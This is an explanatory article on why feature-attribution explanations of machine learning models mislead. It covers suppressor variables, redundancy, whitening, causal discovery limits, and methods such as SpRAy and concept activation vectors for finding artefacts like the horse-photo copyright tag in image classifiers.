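*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives what common methods return for Example A and shows that most of them violate the property. For a linear model, the gradient, LRP and the related deep Taylor decomposition all return the weights, and LIME's scores are roughly proportional to them. Integrated gradients and marginal Shapley values multiply each weight by the feature's distance from a baseline or average. The suppressor also gets credit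 from conditional Shapley values, from partial dependence plots, which show the average output for each value of a feature, and from counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to the input that changes the output.

Two more methods on the list measure how much the model's error grows when one feature is spoiled. Permutation importance shuffles the feature's values among the cases, and pixel flipping removes the feature. With the variances and correlation above, the formulas give these scores:

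| Method | Score for X₁ | Score for X₂, the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Marginal Shapley value | 0.70 × x₁ | −0.71 × x₂ |
| Permutation importance | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Pixel flipping | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Pattern | Above 0 | 0 |

Researchers also use pixel flipping to check other explanations. They call an explanation faithful if removing a feature it scores highly makes the model less accurate. Removing X₂ makes the model less accurate, so an explanation that scores it highly passes the test.

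Pattern, the method in the last row, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In Example A, it gives X₂ a score of zero because the model has subtracted everything that X₂ could predict, which leaves the output uncorrelated with X₂. Two methods that average the output over all cases with a given value of the feature (M-plots and the feature importance ranking measure) also return zero for X₂. A Shapley variant that divides up the share of variance the model explains does too, provided the analyst doesn't retrain the model for each set of features. Wilming and colleagues say these methods succeed because they use the correlations in the training data, which the other methods ignore or use differently.

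The problem also occurs with more than two features. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2023), Wilming, Budding and colleagues trained linear classifiers on synthetic images that combined a known signal, a distractor and noise. Most of the methods they tested, including LRP, LIME and SHAP, could not distinguish signal pixels from suppressor pixels. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the Pattern approach to non-linear models.

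The property has two drawbacks. If a model uses only the marker, and lung opacity is correlated with the marker, Pattern gives opacity a score too, so a developer could not tell from the scores which of the two the model uses. The property is also defined for one feature at a time. Suppose a disease occurs when a person has exactly one of two gene variants, and each variant is independently present in half the population. Neither variant alone is associated with the disease, although together they determine it. A method with the property would have to give both a score of zero, so it would give a geneticist the wrong answer.

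### What readers of the scores get wrong

Ribeiro and colleagues imagined a doctor deciding whether to trust a model's flu diagnosis after seeing that it relied on sneezing and headache. By the same reasoning, a radiologist who saw a high importance score for exposure might reject a model that was correctly adjusting for it.

Importance scores are similarly ambiguous in audits of protected attributes, such as sex and race, because they cannot show whether a model discriminates by an attribute or corrects for it. Wilming, Budding and colleagues describe a disease that is equally common in men and women, and a physiological marker of the disease whose normal level differs between them. A model that subtracts the normal level for each sex makes better diagnoses, but an explanation will list sex as important. Suppose the normal level is 10 in women and 14 in men, and the disease adds 3. A sick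 woman then has a level of 13 and a healthy man has 14. If an auditor removed sex from the inputs, any threshold low enough to detect her illness would also classify him as ill.

Scientists who treat highly scored features as discoveries can be misled in the same way. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014) gives the example of a surgeon who needs to know where a brain function originates to decide where to remove tissue. A brain region could get a large weight merely because its signal helps cancel noise recorded elsewhere.

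Explanations are most dangerous when people use them to choose a treatment. In Example A, the nearest input to (1, −1) that the model classifies differently is approximately (0, 0). Someone following a counterfactual explanation would therefore change the suppressor as much as the informative feature. Neither change would affect the outcome, because each feature is either downstream of the outcome or unrelated to it. Haufe and colleagues call it irresponsible to act on such recommendations to change the outcome itself.

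A developer looking for artefacts may also mistake a marker for a shortcut when it is a suppressor. If portable scanners produced whiter films and staff used them for randomly chosen patients, a good model would use the marker to correct for the whiteness. *Feature salience* (2026) notes that attribution alone cannot distinguish this correction from shortcut learning.

It is less clear how often suppressors mislead people in practice. Haufe and colleagues write that suppressors occur widely, and give examples such as the lighting in photographs and age, which a model may need to interpret blood pressure. They do not estimate how common or how strong the effects are. The proofs establish that a high score does not imply an association, but not that most high scores are misleading.

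### If the aim is only to describe the model

Defenders of attribution can reply that a suppressor deserves its score, because the model does take exposure as an input and changing its value would change the output. On this view, readers are mistaken when they take a description of the model for a description of the world. Janzing and colleagues defended marginal Shapley values on similar grounds. Wilming, Budding and colleagues themselves distinguish features that influence a model from features related to the outcome. In their two-feature example, both features influence the model, but only the first is related to the outcome.

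Haufe and colleagues answer that describing the model is not enough for the purposes people have in mind. They argue that the same weights can have different functions, depending on the data. In Example B, weights of 1 and 1 cancel noise. If the two features were independent and each carried its own information about the outcome, the same weights would combine that information. It is impossible to determine from the model alone which is happening, so an explanation that ignores the data cannot show a regulator how or why the model uses sex. They extend the objection to linear models and other simple models that many researchers consider interpretable without any explanation method.

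Both sides are right, but about different questions. A developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know only which features affect the output, and Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to identify these features. Deciding whether a feature is an artefact also requires knowing how it is related to the outcome. A high score is a reason to investigate the feature, but the investigation has to use other evidence.

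### Low scores for related features

The opposite failure comes from redundancy, where several features carry the same information. Suppose the invented hospital's record has an entry for scanner type that always agrees with the "PORTABLE" marker on the film. A linear model can put a weight of 1 on the marker and 0 on the entry, or 0 and 1, or 3 and −2. As long as the weights add up to 1, the outputs are identical for every patient in the data. The training algorithm determines which weights the model gets. If they are 0 and 1, the marker's gradient is zero, even though the model depends entirely on the information the marker carries.

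Vowels (2022), in *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, simulated a more realistic case with 10,000 observations of eight predictors and an outcome Y. One predictor, X, affects Y only through another predictor, D. A third predictor, K, also affects Y and shares a cause with X. A fourth, H, is caused by Y and equals half of Y plus a little noise. All the relationships are linear, and the correlation between X and Y is 0.92.

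Vowels trained a linear regression, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and a neural network. He scored the predictors by the regression's coefficients, the forest's built-in importance measure, and Shapley values for the forest and the network. He first checked the methods on eight independent causes of equal strength, and every method scored them about equally. In the connected data, X scored close to zero with every method. The regression and the network gave high scores to K, D and H, while the forest gave almost all the importance to H, the consequence of the outcome.

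Removing H did not give X a high score in the regression or the network, where K and D ranked highest. X scored highly in those two models only when Vowels also removed D. This is because D and K together contain everything that X can contribute to a prediction of Y, so X becomes useful to the model only when D is missing. The forest's scores were harder to predict. After Vowels removed H, the forest's most important predictors were C (a cause of X) and D.

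An epidemiologist who used such scores to screen for risk factors would have discarded X, although changing X changes the outcome in the simulation. A developer could similarly dismiss an artefact because its score is low. A low score for the marker doesn't show that the model makes no use of the information the marker carries, or that it would ignore the marker if it were retrained without the scanner entry. In Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup example, the model relied on the names of prolific posters once the headers were removed.

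Vowels recommends finding associated variables by measuring each predictor's mutual information with the outcome, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two are independent, so the exposure setting would get zero and X a high value, regardless of how a model uses them. It does not show which features a model uses, and it would miss the two gene variants because it too considers features one at a time. A developer can still compare it with an attribution to see where the two disagree.

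### Removing the correlations first

Since both failures depend on correlated inputs, one possible remedy is to remove the correlations before training. Whitening is a linear transformation that replaces the features with the same number of uncorrelated ones, each with a variance of 1. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of whitening and a related technique, partial regression, which replaces each feature with the part of it that the others cannot predict.

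For Example A, with both noise variances at 1 and a correlation of 0.8, their formulas give the following weights for the suppressor, relative to the informative feature and ignoring signs:

| Transformation | Suppressor's relative weight |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| Cholesky whitening, which decorrelates the features one after another | 0.69 |
| Sphering, based on the covariances | 0.37 |
| Optimal signal preservation, based on the correlations | 0.31 |
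| Partial regression | 0 |

The suppressor's score of zero is less of a success than it appears, because X₂ still influences the output. Partial regression replaces X₁ with X₁ − 0.8X₂, up to a scaling factor, which is the same combination that the original model computed. The influence of X₂ is now included in the score of X₁.

In their experiments, Clark and colleagues applied 16 attribution methods to models that classify images of 8 × 8 pixels. Each image contains one or two shapes made of four blocks, and a good explanation should highlight the shapes' pixels. In one of the four tasks, the class depends on whether the two shapes have the same sign, so no single pixel is associated with the class. Clark and colleagues sensibly still count the shapes' pixels as correct, although a literal reading of the statistical association property would make these pixels false positives.

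Smoothing the background, which correlates neighbouring pixels and so creates suppressors, made the explanations less precise. Whitening with sphering, optimal signal preservation or a third, closely related transformation made them nearly as precise as with uncorrelated backgrounds, averaged over methods and tasks. Partial regression and Cholesky whitening were among the least effective with 64 pixels, although partial regression had done best with two features. The benefit varied considerably between attribution methods and models.

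Clark and colleagues conclude that whitening does not fundamentally protect against false importance. It removes only linear relationships, and when there are more underlying signals than features, it has to mix informative and uninformative signals in the new features. This mixing could make explanations worse.

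## What it takes to tell cause from effect

A correlation has no direction. Whitening removes correlations but doesn't reveal what produced them, and neither does explaining a model that has learned them. Take again two standard normal variables, X and Y, with a correlation of 0.8. If X causes Y, then Y = 0.8X + E, where E is independent normal noise with variance 0.36. If Y causes X, then X = 0.8Y + E′, with the same noise variance. Both equations imply the same joint distribution (how likely each combination of X and Y is) and the same regression coefficient of 0.8.

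Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, give the general rule. If X has variance σ² and the noise has variance s², a slope of α from X to Y corresponds to a slope of ασ²/(α²σ² + s²) from Y to X. Here that is 0.8/(0.64 + 0.36) = 0.8. A hidden common cause H can produce the same data, if X and Y each equal √0.8 × H plus independent noise with a variance of 0.2. A training algorithm would receive the same data in all three cases and learn the same model, so any explanation of the model would be the same too. The cases differ only when somebody intervenes:

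| What produces the correlation | Regression coefficient in the data | Average Y after setting X to 1 | Average X after setting Y to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Y causes X | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Hidden common cause | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The problem extends beyond normal distributions. Mooij and colleagues show that a model in either direction can reproduce the joint distribution of two continuous variables if the equation and the noise can take any form. In a model where X causes Y, the noise can be Y's percentile among cases with the same X. This percentile is independent of X, and together with X it determines Y. Swapping the variables gives a model where Y causes X. Choosing between the two models requires information from outside the data or an assumption about the form of the equation.

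### Assumptions about the noise

Suppose X is the number on one die and Y is the total of that die and a second one. Subtracting X from Y leaves the number on the second die, which is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 6, whatever X is. In the other direction, a total of 12 means that X is 6, but a total of 7 leaves all six numbers possible, so the errors of any formula that predicts X from Y must depend on Y. Someone who saw only the paired values of X and Y could infer that X causes Y if they assumed that an effect is a function of its cause plus independent noise.

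LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model), which Shimizu and colleagues introduced in 2006, uses this asymmetry for linear relationships whose variables are not normally distributed. Additive noise models, which Hoyer and colleagues introduced in 2009, extend the idea to curved relationships of the form Y = f(X) + E. A program fits a curve in each direction, measures how strongly the errors depend on the predictor, and picks the direction with the weaker dependence. Mooij and colleagues prove that if an additive noise model fits in exactly one direction, one version of this procedure finds the right direction, given enough data and a good enough curve-fitting method.

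Additive-noise methods can do much worse than guessing when the noise is not additive. In simulations reported in *Graph Dirichlet Energy for Fitting-Free Bivariate Causal Inference* (2026), one such method, RESIT, identified the correct causal direction for all 100 pairs of variables with additive noise but for only 5 of 100 pairs with multiplicative noise.

Mooij and colleagues also assume that there is no common cause, no selection bias and no feedback between the two variables. They say they do not claim that their methods can distinguish a cause from a variable that merely shares a common cause with the effect. This is a serious limitation for a developer looking for artefacts, who needs to find out whether a common cause explains the association between the "PORTABLE" marker and pneumonia, because these methods assume that none does.

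With three or more variables, patterns of independence can reveal the direction of some causal arrows. In the invented hospital, lung density and exposure are independent overall but related among films of equal whiteness. If there are no hidden variables, this pattern means that both affect whiteness. Some other graphs, such as the chain A → B → C, the reversed chain and the common cause A ← B → C, can't be told apart this way because they all make A and C independent once B is known.

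Such methods rely on faithfulness, the assumption that variables are independent only when the graph requires it, never because two effects happen to cancel. In *FoundCause*, Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) note that real data often come close to violating this assumption. They trained a neural network on simulated data to output causal graphs directly. Its average F1 score on 14 real and partly simulated data sets was 0.531, the best of 19 methods. A method scores 1 when it finds every true arrow and no false ones, so even the best method made many mistakes.

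### Time, changing environments and experiments

An effect cannot come before its cause. If a doctor ordered antibiotics after the scan, the order did not cause the pneumonia on the film. But time order cannot rule out a common cause, since the marker often appears on a film before anyone diagnoses pneumonia. Dates in medical records can mislead, because they show when staff recorded an illness rather than when it began.

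*Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) presents a method that runs a causal discovery algorithm on interpretable features and a model's output. The method uses the known order between them by specifying in advance that the output cannot cause a feature. The algorithm allows for hidden common causes and sorts the features into causes, possible causes and non-causes of the output. But it assumes faithfulness, so it could miss the exposure setting in Haufe and colleagues' Example B, whose direct and indirect effects on the output cancel exactly.

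Data from several environments, such as different hospitals, provide another kind of evidence. Invariant causal prediction (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2016) assumes that the features may change between environments but the way the outcome depends on its direct causes does not. It also assumes that no hidden variable affects both the features and the outcome. The method tests every set of features and keeps each set whose relationship to the outcome is the same in every environment. It returns only the features that belong to all the sets it kept.

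For example, suppose Y = X + noise and Z = Y + noise, so Z is an effect of Y. Each noise term has a variance of 1, and X has a variance of 1 in one hospital and 4 in another. Predicting Y from X gives a slope of 1 in both hospitals, so X passes. Predicting Y from Z gives a slope of 2/3 in the first and 5/6 in the second, so Z fails. X and Z together also pass, because the best prediction is 0.5X + 0.5Z in both hospitals. Using no features fails, because Y varies more in the second hospital. X is the only feature in both sets that passed, so the program returns X.

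The "PORTABLE" marker would fail such a test in the two hospitals described earlier, since 98% of marked films showed pneumonia in one and 50% in the other. If all hospitals used their portable scanners in the same way, the marker would pass. A true cause can also fail if hospitals diagnose the disease differently. Invariant causal prediction is designed to find only causes, so it would exclude lung opacity, an effect of pneumonia that a diagnostic model should use.

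An experiment needs fewer assumptions. If researchers set X at random, nothing else can influence it, so any later difference in Y must come from X. Mooij and colleagues call controlled experiments the gold standard, but note that they are often too expensive, unethical or impossible. These obstacles apply to experiments on the outcome. To test whether the marker affects the model's output, a developer can add it to thousands of films and run the model again, without involving a patient.

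### How often direction-finding methods are right

The Tübingen collection of cause-effect pairs is the standard real-world test of methods that infer causal direction from two variables. Mooij and colleagues assembled 100 pairs from 37 data sets and used expert knowledge to decide which variable was the cause. In one pair, the altitude of weather stations affects their average temperature. The original additive-noise method was right for 63 ± 10% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%, and another version reached 69 ± 10%.

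Mooij and colleagues compared 37 methods, so some were likely to do well by luck. They count pairs from the same data set as one unit of evidence, which leaves 37 units, and estimate that they would need about 120 units for an accuracy of 65% to be statistically significant. They conclude that the results are some evidence that the task is possible, but that the methods must improve before they are useful in practice.

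Later results are not clearly better. *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) tested two versions of a likelihood-ratio test on 98 pairs and reports accuracies of 66.3% and 54.1%. In *One Ruler*, Stienstra (2026) reran several methods under common rules, without tuning and with a decision required for every pair. One method, SLOPE, scored 77.2%, compared with its published accuracy of 82.4%. Stienstra attributes the difference to the original evaluation leaving out pairs on which SLOPE had abstained. *One Ruler* is a preliminary working paper by a single author, who used an AI coding agent for the experiments, so its exact figures need independent confirmation.

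Stienstra's own method, which has no fitted parameters, sorts one variable by the other and measures how well a standard file compressor shrinks the result. It scored 74.7%, with a confidence interval from 63.2% to 84.7%. However, it failed a test of its theory on simulated pairs without noise. Neither direction should have an advantage in those pairs, so the method should have been right about half the time, but it was right only 27.6% of the time.

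A method may also score highly by using peculiarities of the collection as a shortcut. *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026) notes that the collection contains more discrete causes than discrete effects, so a method could do well by favouring the discrete variable as the cause. Mooij and colleagues found that even comparing each variable's standard deviation with its range helped identify the causal direction in these pairs, but not in their simulations.

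### When a partial dependence plot shows a causal effect

If the causal graph is known, a model can sometimes reveal the size of an effect. A partial dependence plot sets one feature to the same value for every case, leaves the other features unchanged, and averages the model's outputs, repeating this for each value of the feature. For a model g, a feature X and the other features C, it plots E[g(x, C)] against x, where the expectation is over the values of C in the data.

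Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that this is the same formula as the back-door adjustment, which Judea Pearl introduced in 1993 to compute causal effects from observational data:

E[Y | do(X = x)] = E_C[ E(Y | X = x, C) ]

The two are equal if the model outputs the true average outcome for each combination of features and the other features meet the back-door condition. This condition requires that none of the other features be an effect of X, even an indirect one, and that together they block every back-door path. A back-door path is any chain of arrows between X and the outcome that starts with an arrow into X, whichever way the other arrows point.

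The marker has a back-door path to pneumonia through stroke. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have had a severe stroke. Half of these patients have pneumonia, compared with 10% of the rest. The marker appears on 90% of the stroke patients' films and 10% of the others, and has no other connection with pneumonia. About 38% of patients with the marker then have pneumonia, compared with 11% of those without it. An accurate model that has both stroke and the marker as features predicts a pneumonia risk of 50% for stroke patients and 10% for everyone else, with or without the marker. Its partial dependence plot for the marker is flat at 18%, which correctly shows that stamping a film has no effect. If developers leave stroke out, the plot rises from 11% to 38%, which describes the new model correctly but is wrong as a causal effect.

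Adding more features does not always help. Including a variable in the middle of a chain, or a common cause, blocks the path it lies on. A collider, where two arrows on a path meet, blocks the path when left out and opens it when included. Zhao and Hastie give an example in which one variable is a common cause on one path and a collider on another. Including only that variable blocks the first path but opens the second, so blocking both requires another variable.

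A feature that is an effect of the outcome can never meet the condition, because the arrow from the outcome to the feature is a back-door path with no intermediate variable to adjust for. Zhao and Hastie use students' grades to illustrate the error of treating such a feature as a cause. If studying raises grades, a teacher can use grades to estimate how long students studied, but giving a student extra points will not change the hours already spent. Reading a plot for lung opacity as a causal effect would be the same mistake.

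Zhao and Hastie applied the method to house prices in 506 areas of Boston, using three kinds of machine learning model. They assumed that air pollution does not affect any of the other features, such as crime or distance from the centre, and that those features block every back-door path. In the plots, prices appear to change little as nitrogen oxide pollution rises, until it reaches a fairly high level and prices drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from a confounder missing from the data.

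If X affects another feature, the plot leaves out any influence X has on the output through that feature. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) therefore draws separate curves for the direct effect of X on the output and the total effect, in which the other features change in response to X. The user has to supply a causal model to compute the total effect.

### The cost of reading an attribution as a cause

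In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) use the statistician Galit Shmueli's distinction between three aims of statistical modelling. Description summarises patterns in the data, prediction estimates the outcome for new cases, and explanation, in her sense, establishes causes. Carriero and colleagues argue that what machine learning researchers call explanations are usually descriptions.

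The demonstration uses simulated data on kidney disease, so the true causes are known. Smoking causes high blood pressure, which causes kidney disease. Older age also causes kidney disease. Diabetes causes both kidney disease and insulin prescriptions, but the model has no information about diabetes. Age and kidney disease both make hospital admission more likely, and the data include only hospital patients.

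Carriero and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 simulated patients, using smoking, blood pressure, age and insulin as features. On 100,000 new patients it had an AUROC of 0.80, which means that it would give a randomly chosen patient with kidney disease a higher risk than one without it 80% of the time. Its risk estimates were also well calibrated. They then computed SHAP values:

| Feature | True relation to kidney disease | What the SHAP values showed |
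|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Cause, through blood pressure | Least important feature |
| Age | Older age raises the risk | Older age lowers the predicted risk |
| Insulin | No effect; diabetes causes both | Most important feature |

A doctor who read these scores as causes might tell a patient that smoking hardly matters, or stop the insulin, which would not protect the kidneys and would probably harm the patient. The scores were still a reasonable description of the model. Smoking adds little to the prediction once blood pressure is known, and insulin is informative because diabetes is missing from the record.

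Each causal reading violates the back-door condition. Blood pressure is an effect of smoking, so the model's other features already capture most of smoking's effect. Hospital admission is an effect of age, and restricting the data to hospital patients has the same consequence as including admission as a feature. For insulin, the path through diabetes remains open. Carriero and colleagues note that the assumptions needed for a causal interpretation usually hold for at most one feature in a model. This is also true of the coefficients of a simple regression.

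The result for age also matters to a developer checking a model for artefacts. The reversed relationship is real among hospital patients, and the model can use it safely in similar hospitals, although a doctor would probably take the reversed sign as evidence that something was wrong with the model. Using the model to screen the general population would be a problem, because older people there have a higher risk.

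### Does explanation need a causal model?

In *Position*, Karimi (2026) draws the stronger conclusion that explainable AI is a causal problem and that the field has lacked agreement because it has largely ignored this. He groups the purposes of explanation into six questions about the data, the model and individual decisions, ranging from what factors generated the data to why a decision would have been different for another input.

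Karimi's proofs concern structural causal models, which consist of a causal graph, an equation for each variable and a probability distribution for the noise. He proves that the true structural causal model is enough to answer all six questions if there are no unmeasured confounders, and that any different model gives a wrong answer to at least one of them. The second proof is less informative than it sounds, because it defines a correct answer as one that matches the true model and assumes that any difference between two models changes the answer to at least one of the six questions. The conclusion then follows almost immediately. Karimi replies that the theorems are not a tautology, because they define an ideal for practical methods to approach.

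He accepts that the true causal model is "rarely accessible". Learning one from data runs into the problems of hidden causes and indistinguishable graphs described above. He recommends working with partial models that people improve through expert knowledge and feedback. He concedes that correlational explanations may be enough for detecting patterns, biases or anomalies, as opposed to choosing interventions.

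This concession applies to much of the search for artefacts. How hard it is to find a causal model depends on which system it describes, and Karimi separates questions about the program from questions about the world. A program's code contains all of its equations, even if there are too many for a person to follow, and a developer can change any input. So testing whether the marker affects the output doesn't require a theory of pneumonia. Deciding whether the marker is an artefact requires some causal knowledge about the hospital, but much less than a complete model.

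Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) show in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* how an explanation could use an explicit causal model. Their framework combines the model being explained with a causal model of concepts that people understand, such as grey hair or glasses, and a program that turns concepts into images. It keeps the true attribute, such as a person's age, separate from the explained model's output.

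The explanations use the probability of sufficiency:

P(ŷ = b after do(z = z′) | the actual input, for which ŷ = a)

This is the probability that the output ŷ would have been b instead of a if somebody had changed concept z to z′. The causal model determines which other concepts would also change. In the invented hospital, removing the stroke would also remove the marker from many films, so the output of a marker-based model would often fall. Removing only the marker would show the marker's own influence. The framework can therefore attribute an output to a cause that the model being explained never receives as an input, as causal Shapley values do.

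Bjøru and colleagues tried this on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, with a classifier that predicts whether a person is young. In two example photographs, adding glasses did not change the output for either person, but giving the man grey hair changed it from young to old. These examples show how the calculation works but do not test whether the explanations are correct. The researchers used a large language model to choose the directions of the arrows in the causal graph, under a few constraints they set. The explanations also depend on an image-editing network that might change more than the intended concept.

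Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of observational or experimental data can fully determine the causal model's equations. Experts have to supply them, and there is no automatic way to check the result. If the equations are uncertain, the framework can return a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If only the graph and the probabilities are known, it can still estimate the average effect of changing a concept, but not what would have happened in a particular case.

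## Searching many explanations for unknown artefacts

Drawing a causal graph or editing a concept only helps developers who have already thought of the artefact. An attribution can reveal an artefact that nobody suspected, but only if somebody looks at an input that contains it. A heatmap colours each pixel of an image by its relevance to a single output, so it may look reasonable if the artefact is missing from that image. Delzer and Bender note that developers who don't know how common an artefact is would have to inspect many heatmaps before trusting the model. If an artefact appears in 2% of images, there is a 36% chance that 50 randomly chosen images all lack it.

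A single suspicious heatmap is also hard to interpret, because it may reflect an oddity of one image rather than a rule the model follows. Researchers have therefore developed ways to compute explanations for a whole data set and search them for patterns.

### The tag on the horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object, which researchers long used to compare image classifiers. One model was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that feeds summary statistics of small image patches to a linear classifier. The other was a deep neural network. They recognised horses about equally well, with average precisions of 80.5% and 81.6%. Average precision reaches 100% when a model ranks every photograph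 with a horse above every photograph without one.

In heatmaps made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, but for some photographs most of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance lay on a small copyright tag in the lower left corner that named the picture's source. Lapuschkin and colleagues then checked the collection and found that such tags were distinctive of horse photographs, about a fifth of which had one. Researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing this.

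Lapuschkin and colleagues edited photographs to confirm that the classifier relied on the tag. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly weakened the classifier's output for "horse" but hardly changed the network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari that the classifier had correctly recognised as a car, the classifier's output changed to "horse".

The edits establish that the tag is a cause of the classifier's output. They don't show why tags and horses occur together, but a line of text clearly doesn't put a horse in a picture. One source probably supplied many of the horse photographs and tagged its pictures. The test photographs came from the same collection, so the tag helped the classifier on those as well.

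### Clustering the heatmaps

Since four fifths of the horse photographs have no tag, the classifier must have had other ways of recognising horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to find all of a model's strategies without a person reading thousands of heatmaps. A program first computes a heatmap for every image in a chosen set, usually one class. It shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size, which makes the calculation faster and the statistics more manageable. It then groups similar heatmaps by spectral clustering, and a person inspects the groups that stand out. Because the program compares heatmaps rather than images, two similar photographs end up in different groups if the model relied on different parts of them.

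Delzer and Bender set out the clustering in detail. The program gives each pair of heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ a similarity, for example

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖ is the distance between them and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. It can also set the similarity to zero for heatmaps that are not close neighbours. The similarities form a matrix S, and the program computes

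L = I − D⁻¹S

where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix with each heatmap's total similarity to the others. The eigenvectors of L, which are the lists of numbers that L merely rescales, reveal the groups. Each has an eigenvalue, the factor by which L rescales it.

Suppose the invented hospital has four films. The relevance lies on the lungs in two of the heatmaps and on the "PORTABLE" marker in the other two. Two heatmaps of the same kind have a similarity of 0.9, and two of different kinds have a similarity of 0.1. If we leave out each heatmap's similarity to itself, every total is 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.1, and the eigenvalues of L are 0, 0.36, 1.82 and 1.82. The large jump after the second eigenvalue, called an eigengap, suggests that there are two groups. The eigenvector for 0.36 is (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates the lung heatmaps from the marker heatmaps. With thousands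 of heatmaps, the program uses the first few eigenvectors as coordinates, and an ordinary clustering algorithm, or a person looking at a two-dimensional map, identifies the groups.

SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's explanations for horse photographs. In one, the relevance lay on a horse and rider, and in another, on wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. In the other two, the classifier relied on the tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide ones in the other. The tag probably formed two groups because resizing moves it to a different place in each format.

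SpRAy also found an artefact in the neural network, which had seemed the more reliable of the two models. The network accepts only square images, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels along their borders. In aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected the output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this.

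### Searching by concept

Clustering ordinary heatmaps works best when an artefact always appears in the same place. A ruler in a photograph of a skin lesion can lie anywhere, at any angle, so the heatmaps that highlight it may have little in common. Researchers therefore also search a network's internal layers, where the same unit may respond to a ruler wherever it lies. The numbers that a layer's units output for an image are called activations.

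The simplest approach is to look at the images that most activate each individual unit, or for which that unit is most relevant to the output. However, several units may respond to the same thing, and one unit may respond to several unrelated things. A concept such as "ruler" may instead correspond to a combination of units, which researchers treat as a direction in the space of activations.

Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors, or CAVs, in 2018 to find such directions. A developer collects images with and without the concept, records their activations in one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The classifier's weights form the vector v. The model's sensitivity to the concept is then

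S = ∇f(a) · v

where a stands for the activations and ∇f(a) is the gradient of the output with respect to them. S measures how fast the output changes when the activations move slightly towards the concept. Delzer and Bender advise taking all the example images from one class. If most films with the marker also showed pneumonia, the vector would otherwise mix the marker with the disease.

CAVs have the same problem with suppressors as the weights of any linear model. If one unit responds to the marker plus noise and another only to that noise, as in Haufe and colleagues' Example A, the CAV can depend as much on the second unit as on the first.

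Pattern-CAVs avoid this by using the covariance between each unit's activation and the concept label, divided by the label's variance. In the example, a Pattern-CAV depends only on the first unit. In *Ensuring medical AI safety* (2025), Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues nevertheless use classifier weights to detect which images contain an artefact, because these weights cancel noise. This improves detection, even though it distorts the direction of the concept.

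Concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2023, produces a separate heatmap for each concept. It works like LRP but sends relevance back only through selected units. An ordinary heatmap might mark a smiling mouth and a watermark together, while this method can show them in separate heatmaps.

CAVs require examples of the concept, so a developer must already have found some. Other methods look for directions without examples. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which activations vary most, and sparse autoencoders re-express the activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Pahde and colleagues point out that the directions found by decomposing activations statistically may not include one that matches the artefact, and that somebody still has to work out what each direction represents.

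### Artefacts in four medical data sets

Pahde and colleagues combined these methods into a procedure in which a developer finds a few affected cases, uses them to find the rest, and then locates the artefact within each case. They tested it on three image collections and one collection of electrocardiograms (ECGs), using artefacts already in the images and others they added.

| Data set | Artefacts already present | Artefact added |
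|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019, skin lesions | Plasters near benign lesions; rulers and skin markings beside malignant ones | Black circle, as in a microscope view, on melanomas |
| HyperKvasir, images of the digestive tract | Insertion tubes, mostly in images without abnormalities | Timestamp on images showing disease |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | Pacemakers, more common in patients with enlarged hearts | Extra brightness on films with enlarged hearts |
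| PTB-XL, ECGs | None examined | Static noise in the first second of one lead, for patients with a thickened left ventricle |

The added artefacts greatly reduced accuracy. When Pahde and colleagues put the black circle on test images of every class, one network's accuracy on skin lesions fell from 87% to 28%. The timestamp reduced accuracy from 97% to 62%, and the extra brightness from 81% to 44%.

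Pahde and colleagues searched one class at a time, because otherwise the groups might correspond to different diagnoses. For melanomas, clustering the ordinary heatmaps revealed the black circle, which always has the same shape and position, but left the images with rulers scattered. When they instead clustered relevance scores from an internal layer, the ruler images formed a group. They also compared the network's units with one another and found unusual ones that responded to rulers, white hair or a bluish tint.

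No single search found every artefact. The timestamp and the static noise were so common in their classes that they did not clearly stand out as unusual. To find such artefacts, Pahde and colleagues suggest describing all the typical ways a model reaches an output, not only the outliers. The extra brightness was hard to recognise by examining the network's units but easy to find by clustering cases.

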